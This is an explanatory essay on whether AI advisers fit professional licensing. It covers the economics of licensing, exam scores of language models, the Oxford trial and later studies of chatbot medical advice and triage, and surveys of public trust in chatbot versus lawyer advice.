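# AI advisers, public trust in expertise, and the role of professional licensing bodies

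## What a professional license does, and what a commons of expertise is

A professional license is legal permission to practice a profession. A state grants it to applicants who prove their competence and character, and can later suspend or withdraw it. About one in four American jobs, from barbering to law, requires a license, according to Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025). The courts, bars and state boards that grant licenses are called licensing bodies, and they also supervise and discipline license holders.

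AI assistants, meaning general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, hold no professional licenses. But they pass the examinations that people must pass to practice law and medicine, and millions of people ask them legal and medical questions. The familiar worry is that someone will act on bad advice and be harmed. Another is that a society that takes its advice from unlicensed software may gradually lose some of its trust in experts, along with some of the shared knowledge that both the experts and the software draw on. Both worries are easier to assess after looking at everything a license involves, because the examination is only a small part of it.

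### The parts of a license

Each state has a Medical Practice Act that sets the requirements for practicing medicine there and authorizes a medical board to enforce them, according to the Federation of State Medical Boards, the boards' national association. Judges hold the equivalent power over the practice of law. In most states the supreme court decides who may practice and leaves the daily work of admissions and complaints to a bar or to an agency of its own. Some states require every lawyer to join the bar, while in others the bar association is voluntary and the court's agencies regulate lawyers.

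The first requirement for a professional license is education. The Federation's guide *About Physician Licensure* lists a medical degree, usually four years of study after college, and then at least one year of residency, in which a junior doctor treats real patients in a hospital while a senior doctor watches and steps in when something goes wrong. Some states require two or three years of residency. Lawyers typically spend three years in law school after college. An AI assistant's training covers much of the same reading but includes nothing like a residency.

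The examination is the licensing requirement that an AI assistant meets most easily. How much a pass proves depends on whom the examination screens out. In *Regulation of Charlatans in High-Skill Professions*, the finance economists Berk and van Binsbergen (2019) put the 2015 pass rates for the three steps of the medical examination at 96 to 98 percent, compared with 58 percent for the bar examination. The medical examination therefore turns away very few of the people who take it. Most of the selection happens earlier, in admissions and training, so a pass is weaker evidence about a candidate that skipped those stages. Berk and van Binsbergen add, on anecdotal evidence, that even highly skilled practitioners cannot pass without studying for the test, which suggests that it measures skill only indirectly.

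Medical boards also assess character. They try to predict how applicants will behave unsupervised by asking about criminal convictions, malpractice settlements and health, and by searching a national data bank for past discipline. An AI assistant has no such history to search. The nearest equivalent is testing a model's behavior before release, and someone would have to repeat the tests for every new version.

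Licensed professionals also owe their clients competence, confidentiality and loyalty. The duty of competence continues after admission, so doctors renew their licenses every year or two, and in nearly all states they must show that they have kept studying. A lawyer may not reveal what a client has said without the client's consent, and in most circumstances a court cannot force the lawyer to. Loyalty means putting the client's interests ahead of one's own. An AI assistant may well give competent answers, and the company behind it may promise privacy in its terms of service, but the company can rewrite those terms and no professional body enforces them.

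Claudia Haupt, a law professor at Northeastern University, argues in *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice* that when software gives professional advice, the duties of loyalty and care should be those of the profession, and they should bind the human professional who uses the software. That works well when a doctor consults a diagnostic program, because the duties bind the doctor. But Haupt was writing when AI seldom advised anyone on its own, and noted that the licensing question would become pressing once it did. AI now does so routinely, and when a person at home asks an assistant about a lease or a rash, there is no professional for the duties to bind.

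Discipline is the part of licensing that fits AI advisers worst. A medical board can revoke a license, restrict it, order remedial training or impose a fine, according to a presentation by the Federation of State Medical Boards (2013). Fear of these penalties keeps people to the standard, but as Haupt observes, it is unlikely to do the same for a machine-learning system. A state could punish the programmers instead, but that makes less sense the further the system's behavior is from anything they chose.

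Few human professionals lose their licenses, though. Berk and van Binsbergen count 290 revocations among 931,921 licensed doctors in 2015, or 0.03 percent, and 706 temporary suspensions. About 0.10 percent of lawyers were disbarred. It is hard to tell whether such low rates reflect good screening at entry, which is roughly how Berk and van Binsbergen see medicine, or a profession's reluctance to punish its own members. The same paper cites a finding that 1 percent of doctors account for 32 percent of malpractice settlements, and that very few of those doctors lose their licenses.

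The last part is exposure to malpractice claims. A client harmed by bad advice can sue, and courts judge the professional against the ordinary practice of the profession. A lawyer, for example, must show the competence and diligence that lawyers normally show in similar circumstances. An AI company could face some form of this liability. Haupt suggests that product liability law might apply instead to autonomous systems, in which case courts would ask what a consumer would expect of the product or weigh its risks against its usefulness. The professional standard is itself unsettled, and it becomes stranger if software gets better at diagnosis than the doctors whose practice defines it. Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a Vanderbilt law professor who has written a book on licensing boards, told Marketplace that when ChatGPT produces a contract it is "hard to know who to sue", since the possible defendants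 include the person who typed the request and the company.

One option is to impose the duties on the companies instead of the software. An opinion piece that the regulators' association CLEAR summarized in *Licensing questions when AI provides "professional advice"* proposes this. Companies that build or deploy AI for professional purposes would have to test its accuracy, disclose its limits, keep records, identify conflicts of interest, provide human oversight and answer for foreseeable harm. These rules would reproduce much of the competence and loyalty that a license requires, but the companies could not be expelled from the profession because no licensing body ever admitted them.

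Licensing laws restrict who may do certain work and who may use certain titles. Unauthorized practice is when someone without a license does work that the law reserves for license holders. The reserved work is usually advice, which means applying law or medicine to one person's circumstances, while anyone may give general information. Title protection is a separate, narrower rule that bars people without a license from calling themselves doctors or lawyers, whatever work they do. In most states, even a medical graduate may not present themselves to the public as a physician without a license.

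### Why markets for advice go wrong

Licensing is expensive, and a skeptic could ask why clients shouldn't choose for themselves. The standard answer comes from *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), which uses the example of used cars. Sellers know whether a car is good and buyers don't, so good and bad cars fetch the same price, and owners of good cars decline to sell. In Akerlof's model, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, a seller values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so every car should be sold. But at any price *p* up to 2, only cars of quality *p* or less are offered. Their average quality is *p*/2, which is worth three-quarters of *p* to a buyer, so nobody buys at any price.

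The same thing can happen to advice. Suppose three advisers are worth 30, 60 and 90 to a client, and need 25, 48 and 72 to stay in business. Each is worth more than they cost. But clients can't tell them apart, so they pay the average value of 60. The adviser worth 90 needs 72, so they leave. The average then falls to 45, which is less than the 48 the adviser worth 60 needs, so that adviser leaves too, and clients end up paying 30 for the worst of the three.

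Akerlof named the licensing of doctors, lawyers and barbers among the institutions that counteract this. Leland, in *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* (1979), worked out when a minimum standard, such as a license requirement, helps. In the example, a standard that shuts out the adviser whose advice is worth 30 raises the average value to 75. That covers the 48 and the 72 that the two better advisers need, so they stay. The table compares this standard with some alternatives, assuming that each adviser who stays serves one client. The gain is what the advice is worth minus what the advisers need.

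| Rule | Advisers who stay | Price | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No standard | 30 | 30 | 5 |
| Standard bars the adviser worth 30 | 60 and 90 | 75 | 30 |
| Standard bars all but the adviser worth 90 | 90 | 90 | 18 |
| Clients can see quality | 30, 60 and 90 | 30, 60 and 90 | 35 |

The standard multiplies the gain by six but leaves some clients worse off. A client with only 30 to spend could previously hire a poor adviser but now cannot hire any, because the price has risen to 75.

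Leland also found that a profession which sets its own standard will probably set it too high, and the third row shows the incentive. With both good advisers in business, the one worth 90 makes a profit of 3. If a higher standard shuts out the competitor worth 60, the remaining adviser makes 18, while the total gain drops from 30 to 18. This matters because, as Allensworth pointed out to Marketplace, licensing boards consist mostly of members of the profession.

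Some economists go further and doubt that clients gain from standards at all. In the example, clients pay exactly what the advice is worth on average, so all the gains go to the advisers. Berk and van Binsbergen argue that clients lose in a profession where skill is scarce. Before regulation, the price already reflects the chance of hiring a charlatan. When a standard removes charlatans, the price rises to match the better advice, which leaves clients no better or worse off. But the standard also reduces competition, which raises the price further. Berk and van Binsbergen disagree with Leland about who enters the profession when prices rise. Leland assumed that better practitioners would, as the two good advisers do above, while Berk and van Binsbergen assume that the supply of skill is fixed and that higher prices attract more charlatans. For medicine, I expect the answer to depend on the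 length of time considered, since training a doctor takes about a decade.

Metzger took a middle position in a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, arguing that lemons markets are a general phenomenon but that a minimum standard may or may not improve on them, so the lemons argument alone cannot justify a license.

Certification is a less restrictive remedy. Anyone may practice, and a trusted body vouches for those who meet its standard. If certificates were perfectly informative, they would produce the last row of the table, with all three advisers working and the client with 30 to spend still served. According to a summary of Leland's model on the blog Healthcare Economist, Leland thought certification would probably be better than licensing where it is affordable. Title protection works similarly.

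This theory does not fit AI assistants neatly. The unraveling starts only if clients cannot tell one adviser from another, and most people who type a question into ChatGPT know that they are not talking to a lawyer. As long as they know this, a poor chatbot need not lower what people will pay for a good lawyer, and the case for banning it is weaker than the case for banning a human impostor. But clients can know that the adviser is software and still not know whether its answer is right. Akerlof thought brand names could help with hidden quality, because disappointed customers take their business elsewhere. That works for hamburgers, but a client may never discover that a will was badly drafted.

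### Professions as knowledge communities

Economists treat the adviser as a seller whose quality is hidden, while legal scholars focus on the adviser's membership in a profession. In *Professional Speech* (2016), Haupt describes the professions as knowledge communities, networks of people who share knowledge and a way of reasoning through training and practice. They solve similar problems using a "shared reservoir of knowledge", which they also help to define and expand. Members disagree, often sharply, but their shared understanding of what counts as a valid argument limits the range of acceptable opinion.

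On this view, a doctor who advises a patient also speaks for the profession. The patient cannot check the advice and relies on the profession's accumulated knowledge, which the doctor passes on. This explains why malpractice law measures a doctor against other doctors. It also gives licensing a purpose beyond correcting market failures. In *Licensing Knowledge* (2019), Haupt argues that the profession, not the market, determines what good advice is, and that licenses exist to keep the profession's knowledge reliable when it reaches clients. Professions do get things wrong, sometimes for a long time. Homosexuality, for example, remained on the official list of mental disorders until 1973. Haupt replies that professions revise such positions through their own debate, and that a legislature should not do it for them.

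In 2013 a federal appeals court treated the predictions of a fortune teller, "Psychic Sophie," as professional speech, reasoning that she exercised judgment for a client in light of that client's needs. Haupt objects that no knowledge community stood behind her. An AI assistant, by contrast, draws largely on the writings of real knowledge communities, and it can also tailor an answer to one person's circumstances. But it belongs to none of those communities, and none can hold it accountable. Whether its advice counts as professional depends on whether one cares more about where the content came from or about who answers for it.

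Haupt's theory includes a constitutional argument, which a recent U.S. Supreme Court decision weakened. According to a review in Jotwell, she holds that the First Amendment should protect advice that falls within the profession's shared ways of reasoning, and that practitioners who reject those ways of reasoning lose the protection. *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) concerned a Colorado law that barred licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. The Court held, by eight votes to one, that the law regulated speech by viewpoint when applied to a counselor who only talks with clients, and was subject to much stricter review. The justices refused to make an exception for speech that a state considers substandard care.

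The ruling leaves the older parts of the license in place. The Court distinguished laws about qualifications, which have traditionally not dictated a professional's point of view, and malpractice suits, which require proof that a breach of duty caused an injury. The ruling weakens a board's power to punish words alone. Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Raises Challenges for State Regulation* (2026) reported that it raised questions about boards' authority over potentially harmful practices involving speech. An AI assistant's advice consists only of words, so states that want to regulate it may face the same objection.

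### The commons of expertise

A commons is a resource that many people use and nobody owns, such as a village pasture. Each herder gains by adding a cow but bears only a fraction of the damage to the grass. The commons of expertise is the stock of reliable knowledge, trained people and earned trust that everyone draws on when they need an expert or rely on someone who has consulted one. Its parts deteriorate in different ways, and the people who damage each part may be acting sensibly.

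Knowledge is an unusual commons, since nobody uses up a statute or a drug trial by reading it. Its scarce resource is upkeep. Haupt's reservoir stays full because the people who draw on it also add to it by publishing cases, correcting colleagues or answering questions where others can see them. Someone who asks an AI assistant privately gets a faster answer without troubling anyone, but nobody else can learn from the answer if it is good or correct it if it is bad. People can also pollute the commons. Posting an unchecked AI summary saves the writer time, but other people may cite the page and later models may train on it.

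Trained people take years to replace. Ganuthula and Balaraman (2025), in *The Paradox of Professional Input*, stress that much of what experts know is tacit: they cannot fully put it into words, and novices pick it up by working beside them. Junior lawyers learned to negotiate by watching senior ones, and clients paid for this training through the juniors' billable hours. If software now does the document review and the first drafts, the client saves money and the firm saves time, but the junior loses the practice. A single firm can make up for this by hiring seniors whom other firms trained, so a shortage appears only when most firms do the same. Ganuthula and Balaraman offer this argument about incentives as a perspective rather than a measurement. Software might also turn out to teach juniors well.

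Akerlof noted that where buyers judge sellers by the average, "the returns for good quality accrue mainly to the entire group". Trust in a profession works the same way. A careful doctor makes patients a little readier to believe the next doctor but earns nothing extra for it, and a careless one reduces the trust that others built up. Advice that imitates the manner of a profession can also reduce that trust, if people who get hurt blame the profession or can no longer tell the imitation from the real thing.

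The comparison with a pasture has limits. Many people have never had access to the commons of expertise. In the Marketplace interview, Allensworth welcomed AI as a chance to get legal help to people who cannot afford a lawyer, and an assistant may give them their first access. A loss of trust is also not always harmful in the way a loss of grass is, because the public is better off trusting a bad adviser less. Trust is worth protecting when it is calibrated, meaning that it rises and falls with the reliability of the source. A survey that finds declining confidence in doctors, or growing confidence in chatbots, therefore cannot show damage without evidence of how often each is right.

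## Passing the exam and helping a patient: the Oxford trial

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then its strongest model, and announced that it had passed the bar exam. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) put its score on the Uniform Bar Exam, which most American states use, at 298 out of 400, or about the 90th percentile. The previous model, GPT-3.5, scored 213, around the 10th percentile. According to the ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*, GPT-4 scored 297 when two law professors, Daniel Katz and Michael Bommarito, tested it, which is above even Arizona's high pass mark of 273.

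GPT-4's bar exam score was more reliable than its percentile. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, showed that the 90th percentile came from a comparison with people who sat the exam in Illinois in February. Many people who sit the exam in February failed it the previous July, and they score well below the usual candidate. Martínez estimated GPT-4's percentile against other groups as follows.

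| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| July test-takers | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time test-takers | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

The percentile doesn't affect licensing, since a state admits everyone above the pass mark. The essay scores matter more because essays "more closely resemble the tasks of practicing lawyers", as Martínez wrote (quoted in EDRM's *Bar Battle of the Bots*, 2025), and GPT-4 did worst on them.

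Newer models do better. According to Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini* (2026), ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each missed between 13 and 23 of 200 multiple-choice bar questions. Descrybe sells a competing legal product, so it had no incentive to overstate their scores. In *TW-LegalBench* (2026), five models met the standard for Taiwan's bar exam, which admits roughly the top third of candidates, although other AI models marked the written answers. Essays may still be a weak point. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top human scorers on India's multiple-choice law exams. But on three written papers from an exam for advocates, all five graders gave it a total 9 to 50 points below the human candidate's. Scores on the newest American exam, the NextGen bar exam, can't be compared directly with GPT-4's 298 because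 it uses a different scale, as NCBE's *Bar Exam Pass Rates by Jurisdiction* (2026) explains.

The best AI models score close to the maximum on medical licensing questions. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026) lists a 2024 result of 96 percent on American questions. In *KorMedMCQA-V* (2026), all five commercial models passed the Korean licensing exam, the best with 96 to 98 percent. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested fourteen models in September 2026, some small enough to run on a hospital's own computers. All fourteen scored above the human pass mark of 60 percent on the American questions, and the best scored 94.7 percent.

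A model can reach such a score by reasoning through the case, by recognizing the answer among the choices, or by remembering the question. To separate these explanations, Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer choices, and average accuracy fell from 82.3 to 50.9 percent. Part of that drop probably comes from the questions rather than the models, since a question written to go with four choices can have several defensible answers without them. Memory seems to explain less of the score. The strongest models could reconstruct one question in four from its answer choices alone, but they did just as well on the questions they could not reconstruct.

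Someone has to find out what is wrong with a patient by talking to them, without the written case or answer choices that an exam provides.

### Testing the models with people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports the most direct test of whether an AI model's exam knowledge helps the public. Between August and October 2024, a team led from the University of Oxford recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o, one with Meta's Llama 3, and one with Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's.

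Each participant worked through up to two of ten medical scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. In one scenario, the participant played a 20-year-old student who developed a severe headache during an evening at the cinema. The conditions ranged from a common cold to a blood clot in the lung. Every scenario included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out which ones related to the illness.

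Participants then chose the kind of care they needed, on a five-step scale from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind that choice. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right step for each. Four other doctors had listed the plausible conditions, and an answer counted as correct if it included any one of them, which is a fairly generous standard.

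The researchers also gave the full scenarios to the models with no person involved. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each stage.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Model mentions one while chatting with a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5 | under 34.5 | under 34.5 |
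| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |
| Participant chooses the right level of care | under 44.2 | under 44.2 | under 44.2 |

The control group was better at naming conditions with a search engine than the AI group was with a chatbot. They named a relevant condition in a little under half of responses, and their odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the people using AI. They were also more likely to name the serious conditions that a doctor would want to rule out.

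The four groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right level of care. About 43 percent of all responses were correct, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was. This choice matters more for a patient's safety than naming the condition, because someone with bleeding in the brain who goes to the hospital for the wrong reason still gets treated. On their own, the models chose the right level of care only 56 percent of the time on average, so even a participant who gave them every detail and followed every recommendation would often have chosen wrongly.

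### Where the conversations failed

The first three rows of the table show the steps at which relevant conditions were missed. When given the full scenario, the models almost always named a relevant condition. In conversation they did so about 69 percent of the time, because they had only what the participant typed. At least half of the participants who saw a correct suggestion then left it out of their answer.

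Bean and colleagues read a random sample of 30 conversations to find out why. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the relevant information, and in nine of those the participant never added any more symptoms. One participant with the gallstones scenario reported severe stomach pains that lasted an hour, and the model suggested indigestion. The participant had not mentioned where the pain was or how often it came, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and received answers limited to those questions.

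Two participants with the headache scenario both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and discomfort in bright light. The model told one to rest in a dark room and the other to go to the emergency room. Only the second had said that the headache came on suddenly. Bean told the newspaper that "very, very small words make very big differences". A sudden start is one of the main signs of a bleed, so mentioning it should change the advice. But a doctor who heard the first description would have asked when the headache began. The stiff neck and sensitivity to light were also reason enough to worry about meningitis, so resting in a dark room was poor advice even without any mention of a sudden start.

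The models also made mistakes. One recommended a partial American phone number and Australia's emergency line in the same conversation. Others based their answer on an incidental phrase in the participant's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". In two conversations, the model first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail.

Participants then had trouble telling the models' correct suggestions from the incorrect ones. The models offered 2.21 possible conditions per conversation on average, and 34 percent of them were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 percent were correct, hardly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. This is not surprising, since laypeople need help choosing between possible diagnoses. One participant explained their choice by saying the AI "seemed pretty confident". But some participants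 succeeded, including one with the kidney stone scenario who noticed that the model had misread the symptoms and steered it to the right answer.

One limit of the trial is that participants acted out an illness that somebody else had described, and real patients might do better or worse. A person in real pain knows where it hurts without having to remember a paragraph, but may be too frightened or tired to type carefully. Ethan Goh, who leads a group at Stanford that evaluates medical AI, made a similar point to the newspaper. The trial also had no group that talked to a doctor, so it cannot show how much of the missing information a trained interviewer would have recovered from the same people.

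### Why a pass says less about a model

A licensing exam tests a small part of what a doctor does. It is still useful because human candidates who score well also tend to have abilities that the exam doesn't test. A medical student who knows that a sudden severe headache can mean a brain bleed usually learned it in a program that also trained them to ask patients when their headaches began.

A language model learns exam answers from text. It may also have learned to ask patients questions, but its exam score is little evidence of that, because it has not had the training through which a person learns to do both. *Caveat Lector* (2024) makes a similar argument about law. The bar exam was designed to measure human ability, and GPT-4's passing it offers limited insight into how the model would handle a real legal problem.

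Bean and colleagues selected 236 licensing questions about the same conditions as their scenarios and compared each model's score on them with the results of the people using that model. The two were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on the questions while fewer than 20 percent of its users got the scenario right.

The researchers then tested a cheaper substitute for human volunteers, a second AI model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, more often than the real participants did. Their results were only weakly related to the human results on the level of care, and not at all on naming conditions. Developers who test a medical chatbot on simulated patients are therefore likely to miss important failures that occur with real people.

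Exam questions don't test history-taking, the interview in which a doctor finds out what the problem is. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, cite a classic study of 80 new patients at an outpatient clinic. For 66 of them, the diagnosis that doctors reached from the referral letter and the interview matched the one they finally accepted. An exam question supplies the results of that interview. It may state, for example, that the patient has diabetes and skipped an insulin dose, details the patient might never have thought to mention.

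A model may still be able to interview patients, but researchers have to test that ability separately, and several groups have now done so.

### Newer models and real patients

One objection to the Oxford trial is its age. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had retired the model in the study, and that current models were much better at health questions and about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. Bean had called for models to ask more follow-up questions.

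Models that ask more questions may still ask them too late. In July 2026 Hua and colleagues sent three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, opening messages from four invented patients, including a misspelled complaint about vomiting and possible food poisoning. In 9 of the 12 first replies, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. The vomiting patient had diabetes and had skipped insulin, a combination that can be fatal, but none of the models asked about long-term illness or medication in its first reply. With a short instruction to ask the most urgent questions first, the number of replies giving premature advice fell from 9 to 0, but still only one model asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication in its first reply. Four cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they suggest that part of the problem lies in how companies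 set up their assistants.

A much larger study, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), supports this. It invited users of Google's Fitbit app to discuss their real symptoms with an AI system, and 13,917 did. Some got a model that let them lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The others got a system instructed to interview them before offering any diagnosis, and its diagnoses were about 28 percent more accurate on average. For 517 people who later reported a clinician's diagnosis, the researchers asked other doctors to read the conversations and suggest diagnoses. The odds that the AI's list of five contained the right diagnosis were 2.56 times the odds that the doctors' suggestions did.

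That is a strong result, but the doctors could only read the transcript, not ask questions of their own. The researchers also scored the AI's list rather than what the user concluded from it, so the figure is comparable to the second row of the Oxford table but not to the third, where half the correct suggestions were lost.

A trial at a Boston clinic came closer to ordinary care. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients talked to AMIE, a Google system for medical interviews, before an urgent care appointment. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90 percent of cases. Independent raters judged its diagnoses and treatment plans about as good as the clinic staff's, although the staff's plans were more practical and cheaper. A doctor watched every conversation over a video link,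 ready to step in, and never had to stop one. The arrangement resembles a residency, which limits what the trial can show about chatbots used at home. Clinic staff had already turned away anyone who needed emergency care, and the supervising doctor corrected any errors with the patient afterward.

Google researchers also report benefits for people who already have an appointment. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared a plain chatbot with one that followed fixed steps to prepare the user for a visit. 74 percent of users felt prepared after using the structured version, compared with 57 percent after using the plain one. Doctors also rated the structured version's conversations as more thorough. But doctors' and users' ratings of the same conversations were not significantly correlated, so a user's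 satisfaction is a poor guide to the quality of the help.

Follow-up questions may even make users less careful. In an experiment on everyday choices such as renting an apartment, *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that people who had answered an assistant's questions spent less time checking its recommendation and accepted more faulty ones. Nobody has shown that the same happens with medical advice, but the possibility is a reason to measure what users decide as well as what the assistant tells them.

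The evidence on urgency is less encouraging and harder to interpret. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its assistant for health questions. The next month, a team at the Mount Sinai medical school in New York published what Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls the first independent safety evaluation of the product. The team wrote 60 cases and ran each in 16 versions. According to the AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52 percent of emergencies and overestimated the urgency of 65 percent of non-urgent cases. In Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*, the lead author, Ashwin Ramaswamy, said the product did well with textbook emergencies such as strokes but struggled where the danger was less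 obvious.

The 52 percent figure deserves less weight than the press gave it. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, point out that it rests on four of the 60 cases, two involving asthma and two a complication of diabetes. The model also had to answer with a single letter and could not ask questions. The researchers gave the same four cases to six other recent models and got an error rate of 17 percent in the original format and 50 percent when the models answered in their own words. Every free-text error was a recommendation to see a doctor the same day, which the scale counted as falling short of emergency care. Many of the answers also included advice to go to the emergency room if some further sign was present, which is reasonable in a conversation but hard to score as one reply.

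Across all 60 cases, the six models chose an acceptable level of care about 80 percent of the time, and so did ChatGPT Health. This is not directly comparable with the 56 percent in Oxford, because the scale had four steps instead of five and 24 of the cases allowed either of two answers. Models still make dangerous errors in other tests. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 gave the best answers of three models to patients' questions about breathing problems, but all three sometimes underestimated urgency and made major safety errors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) records 23 cases in which a chatbot underestimated a psychiatric emergency. The chatbot reported high confidence in all 23, so a user could not have told these answers from the good ones.

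Overall, the newer studies favor AI that interviews the patient, particularly when a doctor sees the patient afterward. They give much less support to relying on a general-purpose assistant to decide whether something is an emergency. None of them uses current models to repeat the Oxford design, which compared ordinary people using an assistant with people using a search engine and scored what each person decided to do.

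Doctors who study these tools already give similar advice. Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco encourages patients to use them, and told OPB that their advice is "substantially better than nothing" (*ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, 2026). The Oxford result does not contradict this, because the control group could use the internet and so was not going without help. Adam Rodman, who co-led the AMIE study, discourages people from using AI to judge an emergency.

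## Whether chatbots change whom people trust

Besides harming the people they advise badly, chatbots could damage trust in doctors and lawyers in at least three ways. People could stop consulting professionals because an assistant seems good enough. They could blame professionals for AI errors. Or they could become unable to tell qualified advice from unqualified advice, even while still respecting doctors and lawyers in general.

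### How many people skip the professional

Most Americans still get health information from professionals. In a February 2026 poll by KFF, a health policy research organization, about 8 in 10 adults said they had sought health information from a doctor or other professional in the past year, and about 3 in 10 from AI, according to The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026). When the Pew Research Center asked where people get health information at least sometimes, about 85 percent said professionals and 2 in 10 said chatbots. YouGov found that 8 percent of Americans turn to AI first with a health question, while 12 percent first ask friends or family.

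These figures don't show whether the people using chatbots would otherwise have seen a doctor. West Health and the polling company Gallup asked about that in a survey of more than 5,500 adults between October and December 2025, a quarter of whom had used AI for health information or advice (West Health, 2026). They asked whether AI's advice had kept respondents from seeing a provider they "otherwise would have seen" in the past month (West Health-Gallup, *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*). From the answers, Raynes and Maese estimate in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* that about 14 million adults had skipped a visit.

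That is roughly one adult in twenty, and it is the best evidence that AI replaces some professional care. It is weaker evidence of lost trust, because someone who skips the doctor after learning from a chatbot that a cold doesn't need one may trust doctors as much as ever. People also find it hard to say what they would have done without the chatbot.

About 42 percent of people who used AI for advice on physical health never followed up with a professional, according to a KFF poll cited in Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media*. JUCM's *One-Third of Adults Use AI For Health, Avoiding Professional Care* reports a figure of 58 percent for mental health. These percentages include people who had no need to see a professional. Low follow-up is also common among people who get health information from social media, 64 percent of whom say they often don't follow up.

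Some people turn to AI because they lack access to a doctor. In KFF's March 2026 poll, 19 percent of those who used AI for health information called the cost of a visit a major reason, and 18 percent said the same about having no regular provider. Using AI for these reasons doesn't mean they have lost trust in doctors.

Only 4 percent of users say they strongly trust AI's accuracy, according to Raynes and Maese, and PBS reported that users divide almost evenly among those who trust it, distrust it, or do neither. Yet millions of them skipped a visit on its advice. How much people say they trust AI is therefore a poor guide to what they will do with its answers.

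The evidence on law is thinner. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) notes that since ChatGPT's release, the number of people filing federal civil cases without a lawyer has risen more than 50 percent above earlier averages. It also says that the prevalence of legal advice from chatbots is unknown. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one, and many of these people might never have hired a lawyer. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* interprets a draft paper by Shah and Levy on such filings as a hint that AI may be helping people get to court, though Shah and Levy do not conclude this. If that interpretation is right, the rise has more to do with people who lacked a lawyer than with a loss of trust in lawyers.

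Interest in legal advice from AI also depends on the problem. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which 45 percent of participants said they would be likely to use a language model for legal advice. The share was 58 percent for tenancy law but 25 percent for civil disputes.

### Whether people can tell good advice from bad

Schneiders and colleagues then tested how people judge the advice itself, in three experiments with 288 adults living in the United Kingdom. They wrote 18 short legal problems about traffic, planning and property, based on questions from a Reddit forum. ChatGPT answered all 18, and three lawyers answered the ones in their own fields. Each participant in the first two experiments read nine answers from ChatGPT and nine from the lawyers, and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each. The table shows the average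 ratings.

| | Participants | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Source hidden, new participants | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |
| Source shown | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 |

People who didn't know the source of legal advice were more willing to act on ChatGPT's than on a lawyer's, and the result held up when the researchers repeated the test. Among people who did know, the remaining difference was small enough to be chance. Labeling advice as a lawyer's seems to have made people more willing to act on it, but only about as willing as they were to act on ChatGPT's. The statistical evidence for this labeling effect is weak.

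In the third experiment, 110 other people judged whether a lawyer or a chatbot had written each answer. If shown one answer of each kind, they would have identified the lawyer's 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing.

It isn't clear why people preferred ChatGPT's answers. They were shorter than the lawyers', averaging 124 words against 170, but harder to read, and Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality. Tone may also explain the preference, since a lawyer who could lose a license or face a negligence claim tends to hedge, while ChatGPT often sounds certain. If tone is the reason, accountability puts lawyers at a disadvantage in this kind of comparison, because it makes their advice more careful but also makes it sound less sure.

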